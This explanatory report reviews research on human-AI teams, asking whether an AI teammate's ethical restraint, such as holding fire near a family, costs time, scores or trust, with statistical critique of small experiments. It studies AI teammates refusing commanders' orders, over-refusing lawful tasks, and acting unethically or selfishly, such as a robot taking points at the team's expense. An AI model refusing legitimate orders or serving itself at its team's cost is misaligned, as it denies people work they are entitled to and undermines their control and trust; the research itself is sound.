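# Moral Character and Team Effectiveness in AI Teammates

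## What do moral character and effectiveness mean in a team with an AI member?

In human-AI teaming, people and an AI system work on a common task, each with their own role. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study it in aviation, defence, emergency response and healthcare, and often in games that stand in for these settings. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 empirical studies from 2015 to 2025 and found that performance was the most common subject, followed by trust. Few of the studies dealt with ethics, which matters in practice when the AI member could help the team by doing something wrong.

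Suppose that two officers and an AI system have to stop a column of enemy vehicles before dark. One officer watches the sensor feeds, the other commands, and the AI system guides the weapons. The last vehicle stops beside a house with a family inside. The system can strike at once and finish the job, or wait for the vehicle to drive on and perhaps lose it. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) compares two weapons systems along these lines. One finds and hits vehicles dependably but ignores nearby civilians. The other hits less dependably because its designers built in safeguards against killing bystanders. Wood thinks it is a mistake to ask which is more trustworthy without saying for what purpose. Peacekeepers might distrust a highly lethal drone that a regular army unit would trust because of its lethality.

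The case raises the question of how much the team loses in time and results when its AI member holds back. It also raises the question of whether the officers will think better or worse of the system afterwards, and whether they will want to work with it again.

### What makes an AI system a teammate

A pilot sets an autopilot without much thought, but Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, expect that the same pilot would recoil from flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on a machine's decisions in both cases. But the autopilot does one fixed job that the pilot can easily check, whereas the drone has to choose its own actions, and the pilot has to give up control and trust it to help when needed.

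In *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, O'Neill defines an AI teammate as a system that has a distinct role on the team, depends on the people and is depended on by them in their activity and its outcomes, and has some degree of agency, meaning some freedom to decide. Many studies call this an "autonomous teammate." The weapons system in the example qualifies if it may choose when to strike, but it is a tool if it fires only when an officer presses a button, however well it aims. Hackman (1998), in *Why Teams Don't Work*, warned managers that they cannot create a team by declaring that some set of people is one, and the same applies to a firm that calls its chatbot a colleague.

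Team members can depend on one another to different degrees, which affects how much the team loses when an AI holds back. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a scoping review of definitions, uses "teaming" only for the most interdependent form of collaboration, with social bonding added. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* describes four types of task interdependence, in which members work separately (pooled), wait for one another in order (sequential), take turns on parts of a task (reciprocal), or work at the same time and sometimes act jointly (team). An AI that holds its fire gives up only its own share of the result if it and the officers each guard their own stretch of road, but it delays the whole team if the officers cannot move until it has fired.

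The freedom to decide also has a moral side. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey in which most respondents thought autonomous robots should be able to refuse orders that violate some rules of engagement, and they read this ability as a mark of agency. On that reading, a machine that could never refuse anything would fall short of being a teammate. Yet they also think it may be inappropriate to expect a human-AI team to evaluate goals broadly, since the parent organisation sets those. Even people who want an AI teammate to exercise some moral judgement have therefore not settled how much it should exercise.

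Whether an AI is a tool or a teammate also depends partly on perception. Lyons and colleagues write that the distinction is "in the eye of the human beholder", and in one study they describe, about a third of workers saw the intelligent technology they used as a teammate. That share may well have changed as the technology has. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe how AI has developed from passive tools into active collaborators that learn and adapt.

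### The parts of team effectiveness

In the model of Harvard psychologist Hackman, as OpenStax's *Managing Effective Work Groups* presents it, an effective group's output meets the organisation's standards, membership satisfies the members' own needs, and the way they work leaves them able to cooperate on the next task. O'Neill applies the same criteria to teams with an AI member. Whether the two officers and their AI stopped the column, and how quickly, is therefore only part of how effective they were as a team.

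Team effectiveness here means how well the team does its task and whether its members trust one another and can keep working together. The time a task takes is part of how well the team does it, but is worth examining separately because delay is often the first drawback of restraint.

These parts can move together or in opposite directions, and the definitions don't determine which will happen. An immediate strike improves the result and saves time, but the officer who saw the family on the screen may be unwilling to take the system out again, or may watch it so closely that the next mission goes slowly. If the system waits and the vehicle escapes, the result is worse, but the officer may come to rely on the system near houses. The commander may instead conclude that the system fails under pressure and trust it less.

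An equation by the psychologist Ivan Steiner, which Hackman recounts, helps to keep the effects apart:

AP = PP − PL

In Steiner's equation, AP is the group's actual productivity, PP is its potential productivity given what the members bring, and PL is process losses, such as poor coordination or weak motivation. An AI that will not strike near houses removes an option from the team, which lowers PP. If the officers know this and no longer check every target it selects, PL falls too. The team gains only if the saved checking is worth more than the lost option. The equation has no term for gains from working together, and Hackman found no empirical justification for adding one, although he had seen some well-run teams achieve synergy. Taken strictly, the equation therefore implies that trust can reduce a team's losses but cannot raise the team above its potential.

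Hackman's field observations complicate the idea of a trade-off. Teams that went wrong usually did so in several ways at once: clients were unhappy with the work, members grew disillusioned, and the team weakened as a unit. If these parts of effectiveness are linked, damage to trust may eventually harm task results, even when it has no visible effect on the first mission. This evidence comes from observing organisations, not from an experiment.

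How effective a team appears also depends on who scores it. Hackman judges a team's output by standards the organisation defines, so harm to the family counts against the team only if the organisation counts it. A team score (the number by which an experiment or an employer measures task success) may leave it out. Wood points out that the legal principle of proportionality, which weighs expected harm to civilians against military advantage, often requires soldiers not to strike even when they could destroy the target. An army that scored its missions by this principle would record some decisions not to strike as correct. So when acting ethically appears to make a team less effective, part of the apparent loss can come from the choice of score.

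Researchers have measured some parts of team effectiveness much more than others. Of the 76 human-autonomy team studies in O'Neill's survey, 70 measured performance and 24 measured trust, but the survey's list of the most common outcomes doesn't include the ability to continue working together. The teams were made up of students brought together to do simulated tasks with limited consequences. Such studies can show how a moral choice affects a team's score in one session, but mostly can't show whether the team would want to stay together.

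### Moral character as conduct

In an AI system, moral character means a stable disposition to act on ethical standards, even when breaking them would help the task. The term describes behaviour and does not imply an inner life. For teams, the most important part of this definition is that the disposition holds when breaking a standard would help, because a system that has never had anything to gain from endangering bystanders has not shown whether it would do so.

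It is hard to judge an AI's character from its conduct. Suppose the mission log records that the AI did not fire at the last vehicle. It may have held back because of the family, or its camera may have lost the target. The team score is the same in both cases, and an officer who sees only the log cannot tell restraint from an error of skill. To tell them apart, people need a pattern over several missions or an explanation from the system. It is also somewhat unclear whose character they are judging. Lyons and colleagues mention the view that people who ascribe goodwill to simple automation are really ascribing it to the designer, though they expect people to credit more autonomous machines with intentions of their own. Similarly, Wood treats built-in safeguards as possible evidence that the people who deploy a weapon sincerely respect the laws of war.

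Restraint itself takes four forms, which differ in what they ask of the colleagues.

The AI may simply refrain from doing something wrong when the choice is its own. For example, nobody has ordered a strike beside the house, and the AI decides not to fire. The team loses an opportunity, but no one's authority is in dispute.

The AI may openly refuse an order, such as a commander's order to strike. The team then has a disagreement as well as an unfinished task.

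The system may carry out part of the order, such as disabling the vehicles on the open road but not the one beside the house. This still achieves most of the intended result, provided the system clearly reports what it has not done.

The AI teammate may instead propose another way, such as blocking the road ahead so that the vehicle has to stop away from the house. A refusal that offers an acceptable way to reach the same goal is a constructive refusal. The alternative takes time to explain and perhaps to carry out, but it may have few other drawbacks.

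Hackman's advice on authority suggests why these differences could matter. He thinks managers should insist on the ends a team pursues and leave the means to the team. An AI that offers to block the road accepts the commander's end and disputes only the means, while one that refuses to help stop the column at all disputes the end, which Hackman would leave to the manager. The wording of refusals varies a good deal, and it may affect whether the commander thinks the AI is disputing the end or only the means. The AI can also be wrong to refuse. If the house is empty and an attack on the vehicle would be lawful, declining is over-refusal, which hinders the team without protecting anyone.

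Most team experiments vary whether the AI does something wrong, and few test what happens when it refuses an order. In *Towards Ethical AI*, for example, Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2024) had forty teams of two people and one AI teammate complete three missions, and in each mission the AI took either an ethical or an unethical action. This kind of comparison shows how people respond to a teammate that does wrong. How they would respond to one that refuses an order can only be inferred, because refusal puts the AI in conflict with a member of its own team.

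### How colleagues judge a teammate

The most useful account of what the officers might be judging comes from a paper that predates AI teammates by decades. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. This definition separates trust from cooperation, since people cooperate with those they distrust when a third party will punish cheating. It also separates trust from predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict his reaction, so they keep bad news from him.

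In this model, trust depends on the truster's general propensity to trust and on three perceived qualities of the other party. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party wants to do good to the truster, apart from any selfish motive. Integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable. People infer it from the consistency of past actions, reports from others, signs of a strong sense of justice, and whether actions match words. Integrity is the closest of the three to moral character. But it is judged by the truster's own standards, so two officers may disagree about whether a held strike shows integrity if only one of them accepts the principle behind it.

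In Mayer and colleagues' model of trust, someone can be benevolent toward one person and still lack integrity, and for an AI teammate this may be the model's most important feature. They imagine an able manager who lacks integrity but favours one employee, giving him resources even at other people's expense. The employee has reason to trust the manager, but also reason to wonder when the manager will mistreat him too. An AI that endangers a family to bring its team home early puts the officers in much the same position. Mayer and colleagues leave open whether the employee trusts the manager, and say that it depends partly on the employee's propensity to trust. They also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before the truster has had much chance to observe benevolence. If this also holds for trust in machines, short experiments measure trust at the stage when a moral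 failing matters most.

Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman built a questionnaire to measure trust in both people and machines, which they describe in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023). They expected to find two dimensions of trust. They asked people whether each of 62 words, such as "skilled" and "honest", was closer to trusting an agent to complete a task or to trusting it not to put someone at risk. The ratings fell into four groups: capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. Performance trust is the belief that a teammate is capable and reliable, and moral trust is the belief that it is ethical and sincere. The HRI Scale Database reproduces the sixteen items of this four-group version in *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024). They include "consistent" and "competent" for performance trust, and "candid" and "has integrity" for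 moral trust.

In a later study, 92 people sorted 41 terms into groups they created themselves, and a fifth dimension appeared, benevolence, which Malle and Ullman classify as moral. This complicates the case of the house. Concern for colleagues and respect for ethical standards both raise moral trust on the newer scale, but an AI that harms outsiders for the team's sake may seem to care about its colleagues without respecting ethical standards, and a single average for moral trust could hide that difference.

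The questionnaire lets people answer "Does Not Fit" where they find it absurd to call a machine sincere, and they use this option more for simple robots. One weakness is that scores on the subscales tend to correlate highly, often above 0.50, and statistical analysis of people's ratings typically finds only two factors, performance and moral. So when an AI does wrong and its performance ratings also fall, people may have come to doubt its competence, or a general dislike may have affected all their answers. Malle and Ullman report evidence that the subscales do not all measure the same thing, since each one responded differently to information about its own dimension in Ullman's dissertation.

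In practice, people can also trust an AI teammate more in one way than the other. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, people did a team task with a simulated AI teammate that committed ethical violations, then discussed it in focus groups. They trusted it less, but felt they could still trust it to perform tasks. This evidence is about an AI that does wrong, so it doesn't show whether an AI that refuses would gain moral trust but lose performance trust.

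### The hypothesis that ethics pays

In *Modeling and Guiding the Creation of Ethical Human-AI Teams*, Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues (2021) model how an ethical team forms. Every member, human or AI, brings an ethical ideology, meaning the principles that guide its work. Members display these principles in how they communicate and do the task. A common ideology develops from this exchange and in turn shapes the individual members, so the AI has to be able to adapt to the team it joins. The process produces mutual trust, shared understanding and the shared ideology itself, which help keep the team ethical over time. Flathmann and colleagues add that any team will produce such outputs, but their quality depends on how ethical the team is.

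Related research supports the link between trust and performance. *The Role of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Teammates in Enhancing Team Performance*, a review of 37 papers, treats trust as essential to effective collaboration and predicts that ethical AI teammates will build it by reducing uncertainty and ensuring fairness. Drawing on research on human teams, Lyons and colleagues suggest that members who trust one another should loaf less and put more effort into the common goal. In Steiner's terms, trust reduces process losses. The combined hypothesis is that ethical conduct builds trust, which in turn improves performance.

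In this model, the AI adapts to the team's ideology, so a careless team will teach it carelessness. This is hard to reconcile with moral character, because a disposition that changes with whoever is present is not stable. *Adaptive Autonomy as a Means for Implementing Shared Ethics in Human-AI Teams*, a related proposal, has the same problem, since its AI keeps updating its ethical code from what it observes of the team. As an outside check, Flathmann and colleagues want people to take courses in the ethical use of AI, and they want someone to evaluate the team's interactions and outputs against external regulations as well as the team's own standards. How well the model protects a family in a house depends heavily on that check.

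The hypothesis also leaves out the direct effect of restraint on the task, which can be negative regardless of its effect on trust. In the case of the two officers, the hypothesis holds only if they trust the system more because it held its fire, that trust changes how they work with it, and the change helps the team more than the vehicle's escape hurts it.

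## Do teams perform worse when their AI member acts ethically?

In the most direct experiment on this question (Schelble et al., *Human Factors*, online 2022, print 2024), teams with an ethical AI member took longer over their missions than teams whose AI acted unethically, but their scores did not differ detectably. The experiment varied whether the AI did wrong and did not test what happens when an AI refuses an order. People trusted the unethical AI less, which fits the hypothesis that ethical AI helps teams, but the scores support neither that hypothesis nor the opposite expectation that ethical AI must worsen their results.

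### The forty-team experiment

The teams worked in a synthetic task environment, a simulation built to study teamwork under controlled conditions. In each of the three missions, the AI acted ethically or unethically, and an apology or a denial followed. Schelble and colleagues recorded the team's performance. They also asked people how ethical they thought the AI was and how much they trusted the AI, their human teammate and the team as a whole.

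People clearly noticed the wrongdoing, since they rated the unethical AI as substantially more unethical. If they had missed it, equal scores would not show how teams cope with a teammate that does wrong. They also trusted the AI and the whole team significantly less, which matters if effectiveness includes being able to keep working together.

Neither the apology nor the denial effectively restored trust. But because one or the other followed each act, the design can't show what would have happened to trust if the AI had stayed silent. It is also a weak test of whether an apology works better than a denial. If half the teams had an unethical AI, and half of those heard apologies, the comparison is between two groups of ten teams. A simple test on groups that small reliably detects only very large differences, of about 1.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely results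 spread around their average).

The drop in trust is probably not limited to the acts used in this experiment. In the scenario study in the first half of *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, people read about an AI teammate that recommended actions which either followed or broke a set of ethical principles. Violations affected both how ethical the AI seemed and how much people trusted it, but the type of violation affected only how ethical it seemed.

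### How much forty teams can show

Schelble and colleagues overstate the evidence when they conclude that ethical violations "do not negatively impact team score." Failing to detect a difference is good evidence that there is none only if the experiment would probably have detected a difference large enough to matter.

Suppose the forty teams divided evenly, twenty with an ethical AI and twenty with an unethical one, and the analysis simply compared the two averages. The smallest difference that such a comparison reliably detects is roughly

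(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

standard deviations, where n is the number of teams in each condition. The 1.96 comes from the usual rule that chance alone should produce a "significant" result only 5% of the time. The 0.84 is the extra margin needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. With n at 20 the formula gives 0.89, and the exact calculation for small samples gives 0.91.

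If teams scored around 70 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, the experiment would reliably detect a gap of nine points. Most managers would care about a gap of five, but the experiment would miss it about two times in three. The table shows the same calculation for several sizes of true difference.

| True difference in score (standard deviations) | Chance of detecting it with 20 teams against 20 | Total teams needed for an 80% chance |
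|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 15% | about 350 |
| 0.5 | about 34% | about 130 |
| 0.8 | about 69% | about 52 |
| 0.9 | about 79% | about 42 |

Even if the two groups had the same average score, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.64 to +0.64 standard deviations. On the imagined scale, ethical conduct could be lowering or raising the team's score by about six points.

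The experiment may be somewhat more sensitive than this, because each team played three missions and averaging their scores reduces the effect of luck. If a team's scores on different missions correlate at 0.5, the detectable difference falls from about 0.91 to about 0.74 standard deviations of a single mission's score. It falls less if the correlation is higher. Adjusting for differences in skill between teams could also make the analysis more sensitive. Even with these improvements, the experiment would not be good at detecting small or moderate effects.

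Researchers would need another kind of test to show that ethics makes no important difference. They would have to decide in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, then show that the true difference is within that limit. If they set the limit at half a standard deviation, they would need about 140 teams.

The result makes a very large effect on the score unlikely in either direction. If the AI's ethical conduct had regularly caused missions to fail, the scores would probably have shown it, even with forty teams.

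### Faster, but with the same score

The difference in time was statistically significant, so ethical conduct did slow teams down. The real difference may well be smaller than the measured one, since small studies tend to overestimate the effects they detect. In a simple comparison of two groups of twenty teams, a difference must be at least 0.64 standard deviations in the sample to be significant, and a modest true effect reaches that threshold only when chance inflates it.

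In their review of 104 studies, Kargarnovin and colleagues divide performance into effectiveness (whether the team achieves good outcomes), efficiency (how much time, effort or friction that takes) and robustness (whether the team keeps functioning as conditions change). In these terms, teams with an ethical AI lost some efficiency but showed no detectable loss of effectiveness. Robustness also matters here because an AI's restraint might do little harm to the team's performance on an ordinary mission but a great deal on one that is going badly.

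How much the lost time matters depends on the job. The two officers who must stop a column before dark may fail to stop the last vehicle if the AI waits for it to move away from the house. A team that has all week to plan a supply route would hardly notice the same delay.

An unethical AI could save time in at least two ways. The unethical act may itself be quicker, as firing at once is quicker than waiting, so the AI finishes its own part of the task sooner. Or people may have worked differently with an AI they distrusted, perhaps by consulting it less. Only the second would be evidence about teamwork, and we can't distinguish the two from a difference in total mission time.

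The meaning of the equal scores depends on whether teams lost points for causing harm. Suppose a team loses points when a strike beside the house injures the family. If teams with an unethical AI still match the others, they must have made up those points elsewhere, perhaps by destroying more vehicles. The equal totals would then hide a trade-off between harm and task success, with the researchers' choice of penalty determining how much task success offsets a given harm.

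If the score instead ignores the family, the unethical AI has the advantage, because it can do harm without losing points. If its team still scores no higher, the wrongdoing has gained the team little except time. This result would be more encouraging for anyone who wants an ethical AI teammate, although the same statistical limits apply. An employer who cares about the injured family would also have to count that harm, which would put the ethical teams ahead.

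Equal scores could also come from two effects that cancel out. The team might gain a few points directly from the wrongful act but lose a few to extra checking or poor coordination caused by distrust. In Steiner's equation, an ethical AI would lower both the team's potential and its process losses. The total score would be the same if neither effect existed. The difference would matter in practice because the direct gain would recur on each mission, while the loss from distrust might grow or fade.

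### Trust over three missions

A companion paper at first seems to contradict the finding that trust did not recover. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues (2023) again studied teams of two people and one AI over three missions. The AI, played by someone working for the researchers, acted ethically or unethically in each mission. After each mission, people answered questions about their trust in the AI and in their human teammate. The outcomes included monitoring, confidence and fear.

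Unethical acts significantly affected nearly all of these outcomes, but trust in the AI had returned to its first-mission level by the third mission.

That level is a poor baseline, however, because trust was first measured after the first mission, when an unethical AI had already done something wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that people would have given the AI 7 out of 10 before they started, then gave it 5 after the first mission, 4 after the second and 5 after the third. Trust would be back to its first-mission level but still two points below where it began. It could therefore recover in the sense of the companion paper while remaining damaged in the sense of the *Human Factors* experiment.

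The papers also address different questions. One is whether an apology or a denial restores trust, and the other is how trust changes over successive missions. Trust can rise for reasons unrelated to an apology. People may get used to the AI's behaviour, lower their expectations, or feel more comfortable as they learn the task. If they have only stopped being surprised, it would be odd to say that the AI has regained their trust.

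However, Kargarnovin and colleagues, in what appears to be their account of the *Human Factors* experiment, write that trust in the AI stayed low as participants gained experience, while trust in the human partner held steady or rose. This differs somewhat from a dip followed by a partial recovery. The papers' different measures of trust may explain the discrepancy, but it would be unwise to rely on either pattern until someone repeats the work and measures trust before the first violation.

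It is safer to treat the two papers as one body of evidence that wrongdoing lowers trust than as two independent confirmations. They describe very similar set-ups and share three authors, and it is unclear whether they also share participants.

In the companion paper, the AI's ethics mostly did not affect how much the two people trusted each other. But those with an ethical AI seem to have felt less fear, paranoia and scepticism towards their human colleague. If the system guiding the weapons ignores a family in a house, an officer may start to wonder what the other officer would tolerate. This explanation is a guess, and the effect is an exception among mostly null results.

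### Why lost trust may not reach the score

In the companion paper, Schelble and colleagues also found that neither trust in the AI nor trust in the human teammate was significantly related to how well each person performed. They note that this result differs from earlier research on human-AI teams in which the AI had failed through incompetence. Perhaps people who think an AI is unethical but capable keep using it for the job, as the focus groups in *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* suggested.

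Distrust lowers a team's score only if people act on it, for example by checking every target the AI selects or by giving it less to do, and if this change in behaviour worsens something the score measures. Either condition can fail in a laboratory. Participants can't replace the AI, so if the mission requires it, they have to use it even if they distrust it. If they have time to spare, they can double-check its work without losing points.

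Research outside ethics suggests that trust can affect team performance. *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* cites work in which trust improved performance, especially when team members depended heavily on one another. In *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence*, ambiguous misunderstandings were particularly damaging to trust, communication and performance in human-AI teams, and loss of trust accounted for part of the harm to team outcomes. This finding may not extend to ethical disapproval, because misunderstandings disrupt coordination directly, while an officer who disapproves of an AI may still understand it.

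Several other results are consistent with a loose connection between people's opinion of an AI and their team's score. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe a game in which people preferred the AI partner that was easier to coordinate with, although team performance did not meaningfully differ. In another study they cover, successful teams rated their own collaboration more highly but did not come to see their AI adviser as more helpful or trustworthy. If trust and results can diverge when no one has done anything wrong, it is less surprising that they diverged here.

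Three missions may also be too few to show the full effects of distrust. An officer who distrusts the AI can tolerate it for an afternoon, but over a year she might ask for another system, stop passing it information, or leave the unit. Kargarnovin and colleagues ask for more studies that follow teams over time in real settings.

Longer studies would not necessarily make an unethical AI look worse. If trust does recover after the second mission, people may adjust to a teammate they disapprove of, and performance might never suffer. The advantage in speed could also add up over a longer study. The short duration therefore leaves the long-run effect uncertain in either direction.

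The null result at least weakens confident claims that ethics improves performance through trust. *The Role of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Teammates in Enhancing Team Performance* correctly cites the *Human Factors* experiment as evidence that unethical behaviour damages trust, but the same experiment found no sign that trust affected the score. The review also excluded conference proceedings, so it did not cover the companion paper, which found no significant link between trust and individual performance.

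### A small body of evidence

There are very few other experiments to make up for the limits of these two. Kargarnovin and colleagues gave each of their 104 studies one main subject. Performance was the main subject of 24 and trust of 15, while ethics came last with five, less than 5% of the total. The labels in their list of studies don't quite match these counts, since performance is listed first for 34 studies and ethics for three, but ethics is rare by either count.

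Their discussion of ethics draws on five studies, two of which appear to be the experiments by Schelble's group. As Kargarnovin and colleagues describe the rest, none compares team scores under an ethical and an unethical AI:

- In a drone-operator training scenario, people were more willing to accept an AI's advice when it adhered to ethical principles.
- In military decision-making simulations, harm to civilians and similar transgressions eroded trust and raised doubts about the AI's judgement.
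- In a simulation of pandemic triage, where teams decide which patients get scarce treatment, people reported more engagement and control when the AI advised and a human decided than when the AI had full control.

The triage study varied who made the decision, so it doesn't compare good conduct with bad. This leaves the two papers from Schelble's group as the review's only apparent evidence on whether an AI teammate's ethics affects performance.

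Kargarnovin and colleagues searched for "human-AI teaming" and "human-AI collaboration", so their review may have missed relevant work on robots or autonomous systems that uses other terms. Their search ended in August 2025. They also chose not to grade the quality of individual studies, because the methods varied too much for a single scale. A null result in the review may therefore come from a study that lacked the statistical power to detect an effect.

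### No direct test of refusal

A limited search up to October 2026 found no experiment comparing how teams perform with a refusing AI and with an obedient one. Such a study may exist, perhaps in robotics or military research that uses different terms.

The gap may partly reflect what researchers expect of an AI teammate. Mirsky (2025) writes in *Bad AI, Good AI* that the field commonly assumes artificial teammates should be compliant and obedient, and questions that assumption. Researchers who take obedience for granted have little reason to design experiments in which an AI refuses, except to study refusal as a fault to correct.

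*I know this looks bad, but I can explain* (Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 156 people responded to scenarios where an AI teammate explained its actions. An explanation raised trust when the AI had disobeyed orders but lowered it when the AI had lied. These results are evidence of how people judge a disobedient AI, but the experiment did not measure performance on a team task.

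A firefighting game comes closest to testing this question during a task. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people search a burning building alongside a robot teammate for about twenty minutes. Players could put out some fires alone and needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a shared fire because it was helping a bystander out of the building, out of the player's sight. Half the players received only the message "I'm busy," while the other half were told that the robot first had to help someone evacuate. The robot became available again after 30 seconds.

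Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at set points in the game. Among players who received no explanation, average trust fell from 8.11 just before the robot declined to 4.26 just after, then recovered to 6.21 by the end. Among those who received an explanation, it fell from 7.95 to 4.74, then recovered to 7.89. The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop, but players who received it ended with significantly more trust.

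Players also completed a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game, but its results are less clear. Scores fell by 6.35 points without an explanation and by 5.79 with one. These falls are almost the same size, although Webb and colleagues stress that only the first was statistically significant. With 19 people in each group, a small difference can put one result just inside the threshold for significance and the other just outside. The ratings during the game are better evidence that the explanation helped.

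The robot had a moral reason for declining, since it put a stranger's safety ahead of a teammate's request. But the player had not asked it to do anything wrong, and the robot only delayed its help. The study also had no comparison group whose robot came immediately, so it can't separate the effect of declining from the effect of continuing to play.

Webb and colleagues report results for trust but not for how well the teams fought the fires. The delay took up only 30 seconds of a 20-minute game, and everything after it ran identically in both groups. The game also forced players to use the robot for some fires, even if they had stopped trusting it.

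## Does a moral failing cost an AI teammate more trust than a mistake?

When people judge one another, a moral failing usually does more damage than a mistake. There is less evidence on machines, and it is less consistent. People seem to react differently to a robot that takes points for itself than to one that is merely bad at its job. But in one experiment, failures of ability upset people more than failures of integrity, and people may keep using a machine after they no longer think well of it. The studies cover machines that do wrong or make mistakes, and some include an AI that passes up a chance to cheat, but none tests an AI that refuses an order.

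### How people judge other people

Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin (2014), in *Moral character information predominates in person perception and evaluation*, asked which traits people care about most when they form an impression of someone. A common answer in social psychology was warmth, a broad idea that combined being friendly with being good, although a con man can be friendly without being good. In a later review of correlational, experimental and archival evidence, *Moral Character in Person Perception*, Goodwin (2015) concluded that morality clearly matters more than warmth to the overall impression when studies compare the two. He added that psychologists still have much to learn about how people judge character in everyday life.

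This result compares morality with warmth, so it doesn't directly show how a moral failing compares with a mistake, which is a failure of competence. Landy, Piazza and Goodwin (2016) come closer in *When It's Bad to Be Friendly and Smart*. They found that people value competence in someone only if the person is moral. The usual explanation is that we judge what someone is likely to intend by their morality, and how likely they are to succeed by their competence. A clever thief is therefore more worrying than a stupid one. If people judged machines the same way, the officers would think worse of an accurate weapons system that ignored the family in the house than of an inaccurate one that did the same.

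*Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (Khavas, Perkins and colleagues, 2021) summarises work by the psychologists Skowronski and Carlston, who found that people give more weight to bad acts than good ones when judging integrity, but more weight to successes than failures when judging competence. Skowronski and Carlston explain that some acts reveal more than others. Dishonest people behave honestly much of the time, but honest people rarely steal, so a theft reveals more about integrity than an honest act does. Skilled people sometimes fail, but unskilled people rarely succeed at something very difficult, so such a success reveals more about competence than a failure does.

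An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose an officer thinks a new colleague is as likely to be honest as dishonest, and that honest people cheat at 1% of their opportunities and dishonest people at 30%. If she sees him cheat once, the probability that he is dishonest rises from 50% to 97%. If she sees him pass up one opportunity to cheat, the probability that he is honest rises only to 59%. Now suppose she thinks he is as likely to be a skilled gunner as a poor one, and that skilled gunners hit a very distant target 30% of the time and poor gunners 1%. One hit makes her 97% sure that he is skilled, while one miss makes her only 59% sure that he isn't. She therefore has good reason to lose more trust in him over the cheating than over the miss, even if both did the same harm.

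### Why machines may be different

The same reasoning can give a different answer for a machine, because the answer depends on what people expect good and bad machines to do. People may expect sound software to get routine tasks right almost every time. If the officer thinks a sound targeting system misses an easy target 1% of the time and a faulty one 30%, a single miss makes her 97% sure that the system is faulty, so she learns as much from the mistake as she did from the cheating.

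People may also infer less about character from a machine's moral failing than from a person's. If a human gunner fires beside the house, the officer will probably judge his character. If the AI does, she may blame a gap in its training data, a careless designer, or whoever chose its settings. Any of these would give her a reason not to use the system, but blaming them isn't obviously a judgement of its character.

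*Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* fits this reasoning fairly well. The experiment compared reactions to human and robot partners who failed in ability, benevolence or integrity. Failures of ability reduced people's positive feelings more when the partner was a robot, while failures of integrity or benevolence reduced them more when the partner was human. Failures of ability also had a stronger effect on negative feelings than failures of integrity, the opposite of what we would expect from the human baseline.

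The experiment measured feelings, not trust. An officer may be furious with a navigation system that sends her down the wrong road and still use it the next day, or feel little about a system that hides its errors yet decide never to rely on it again. If the failure of ability caused participants a larger loss than the failure of integrity, they could also have been reacting to the size of the loss rather than its cause, so a fair test has to make the losses equal.

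### A search game with equal losses

Khavas and colleagues designed a game that does this. One person and one robot form a team and play ten or more rounds, each of which runs as follows:

1. The person and the robot search an area for hidden targets. The person can't see or control what the robot does.
2. When the search ends, the person decides whether to add the robot's score to the team's total or discard it. The person makes this choice blind, without knowing what the robot has collected.
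3. The game then shows the robot's targets and the score they earned.
4. The person answers three questions about the robot's performance and reliability, and the next round begins.

There are two scores, one for the team and one for each member individually, and the three kinds of target affect them differently.

| Target | Effect on team score | Effect on the finder's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Gold star | +100 | 0 |
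| Red circle | −100 | 0 |
| Pink triangle | −100 | +100 |

The instructions encourage everyone to collect only gold stars. In some rounds of the performance condition, the robot collects red circles, which help nobody, so it looks incompetent. In the same rounds of the moral condition, it collects pink triangles, which give it exactly what the team loses. Each person meets only one of these robots, and both earn the team the same score in corresponding rounds.

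This separates character from competence because a player who cares only about the team's points has the same reason to accept or discard either robot's score. Suppose the robot brings back one target a round, and let p be the chance that it is a gold star. The expected value of accepting its score is

100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

points, so accepting pays whenever p is above one half. The robot's own score doesn't appear in the formula. If it finds gold in six rounds out of ten, a player who always accepts gains 200 points for the team, and a player who always discards gains nothing from the robot. Someone who discards the selfish robot's score but would have accepted the incompetent robot's is in effect paying up to 200 points to have nothing to do with it.

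Such a choice could also reflect the player's guess about what the robot will do next, rather than disapproval. Two records with the same number of bad rounds may support different guesses. A selfish robot might seem likely to take more once it has found that it can, while a clumsy one might seem likely to improve with practice. Either belief would change p, so the robot's apparent character could affect how a player treats it even if the player doesn't care about morality at all.

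The 2021 paper sets out the plan, and *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Khavas and Robinette, 2022) describes how the online version ran. About 100 people played ten rounds in 25 to 30 minutes, earned $4 each, and then filled in Malle and Ullman's questionnaire, which measures performance trust and moral trust separately. If about fifty people met each robot, comparing the two groups' average scores would reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.56 standard deviations, which makes the game considerably more sensitive than the forty-team experiment.

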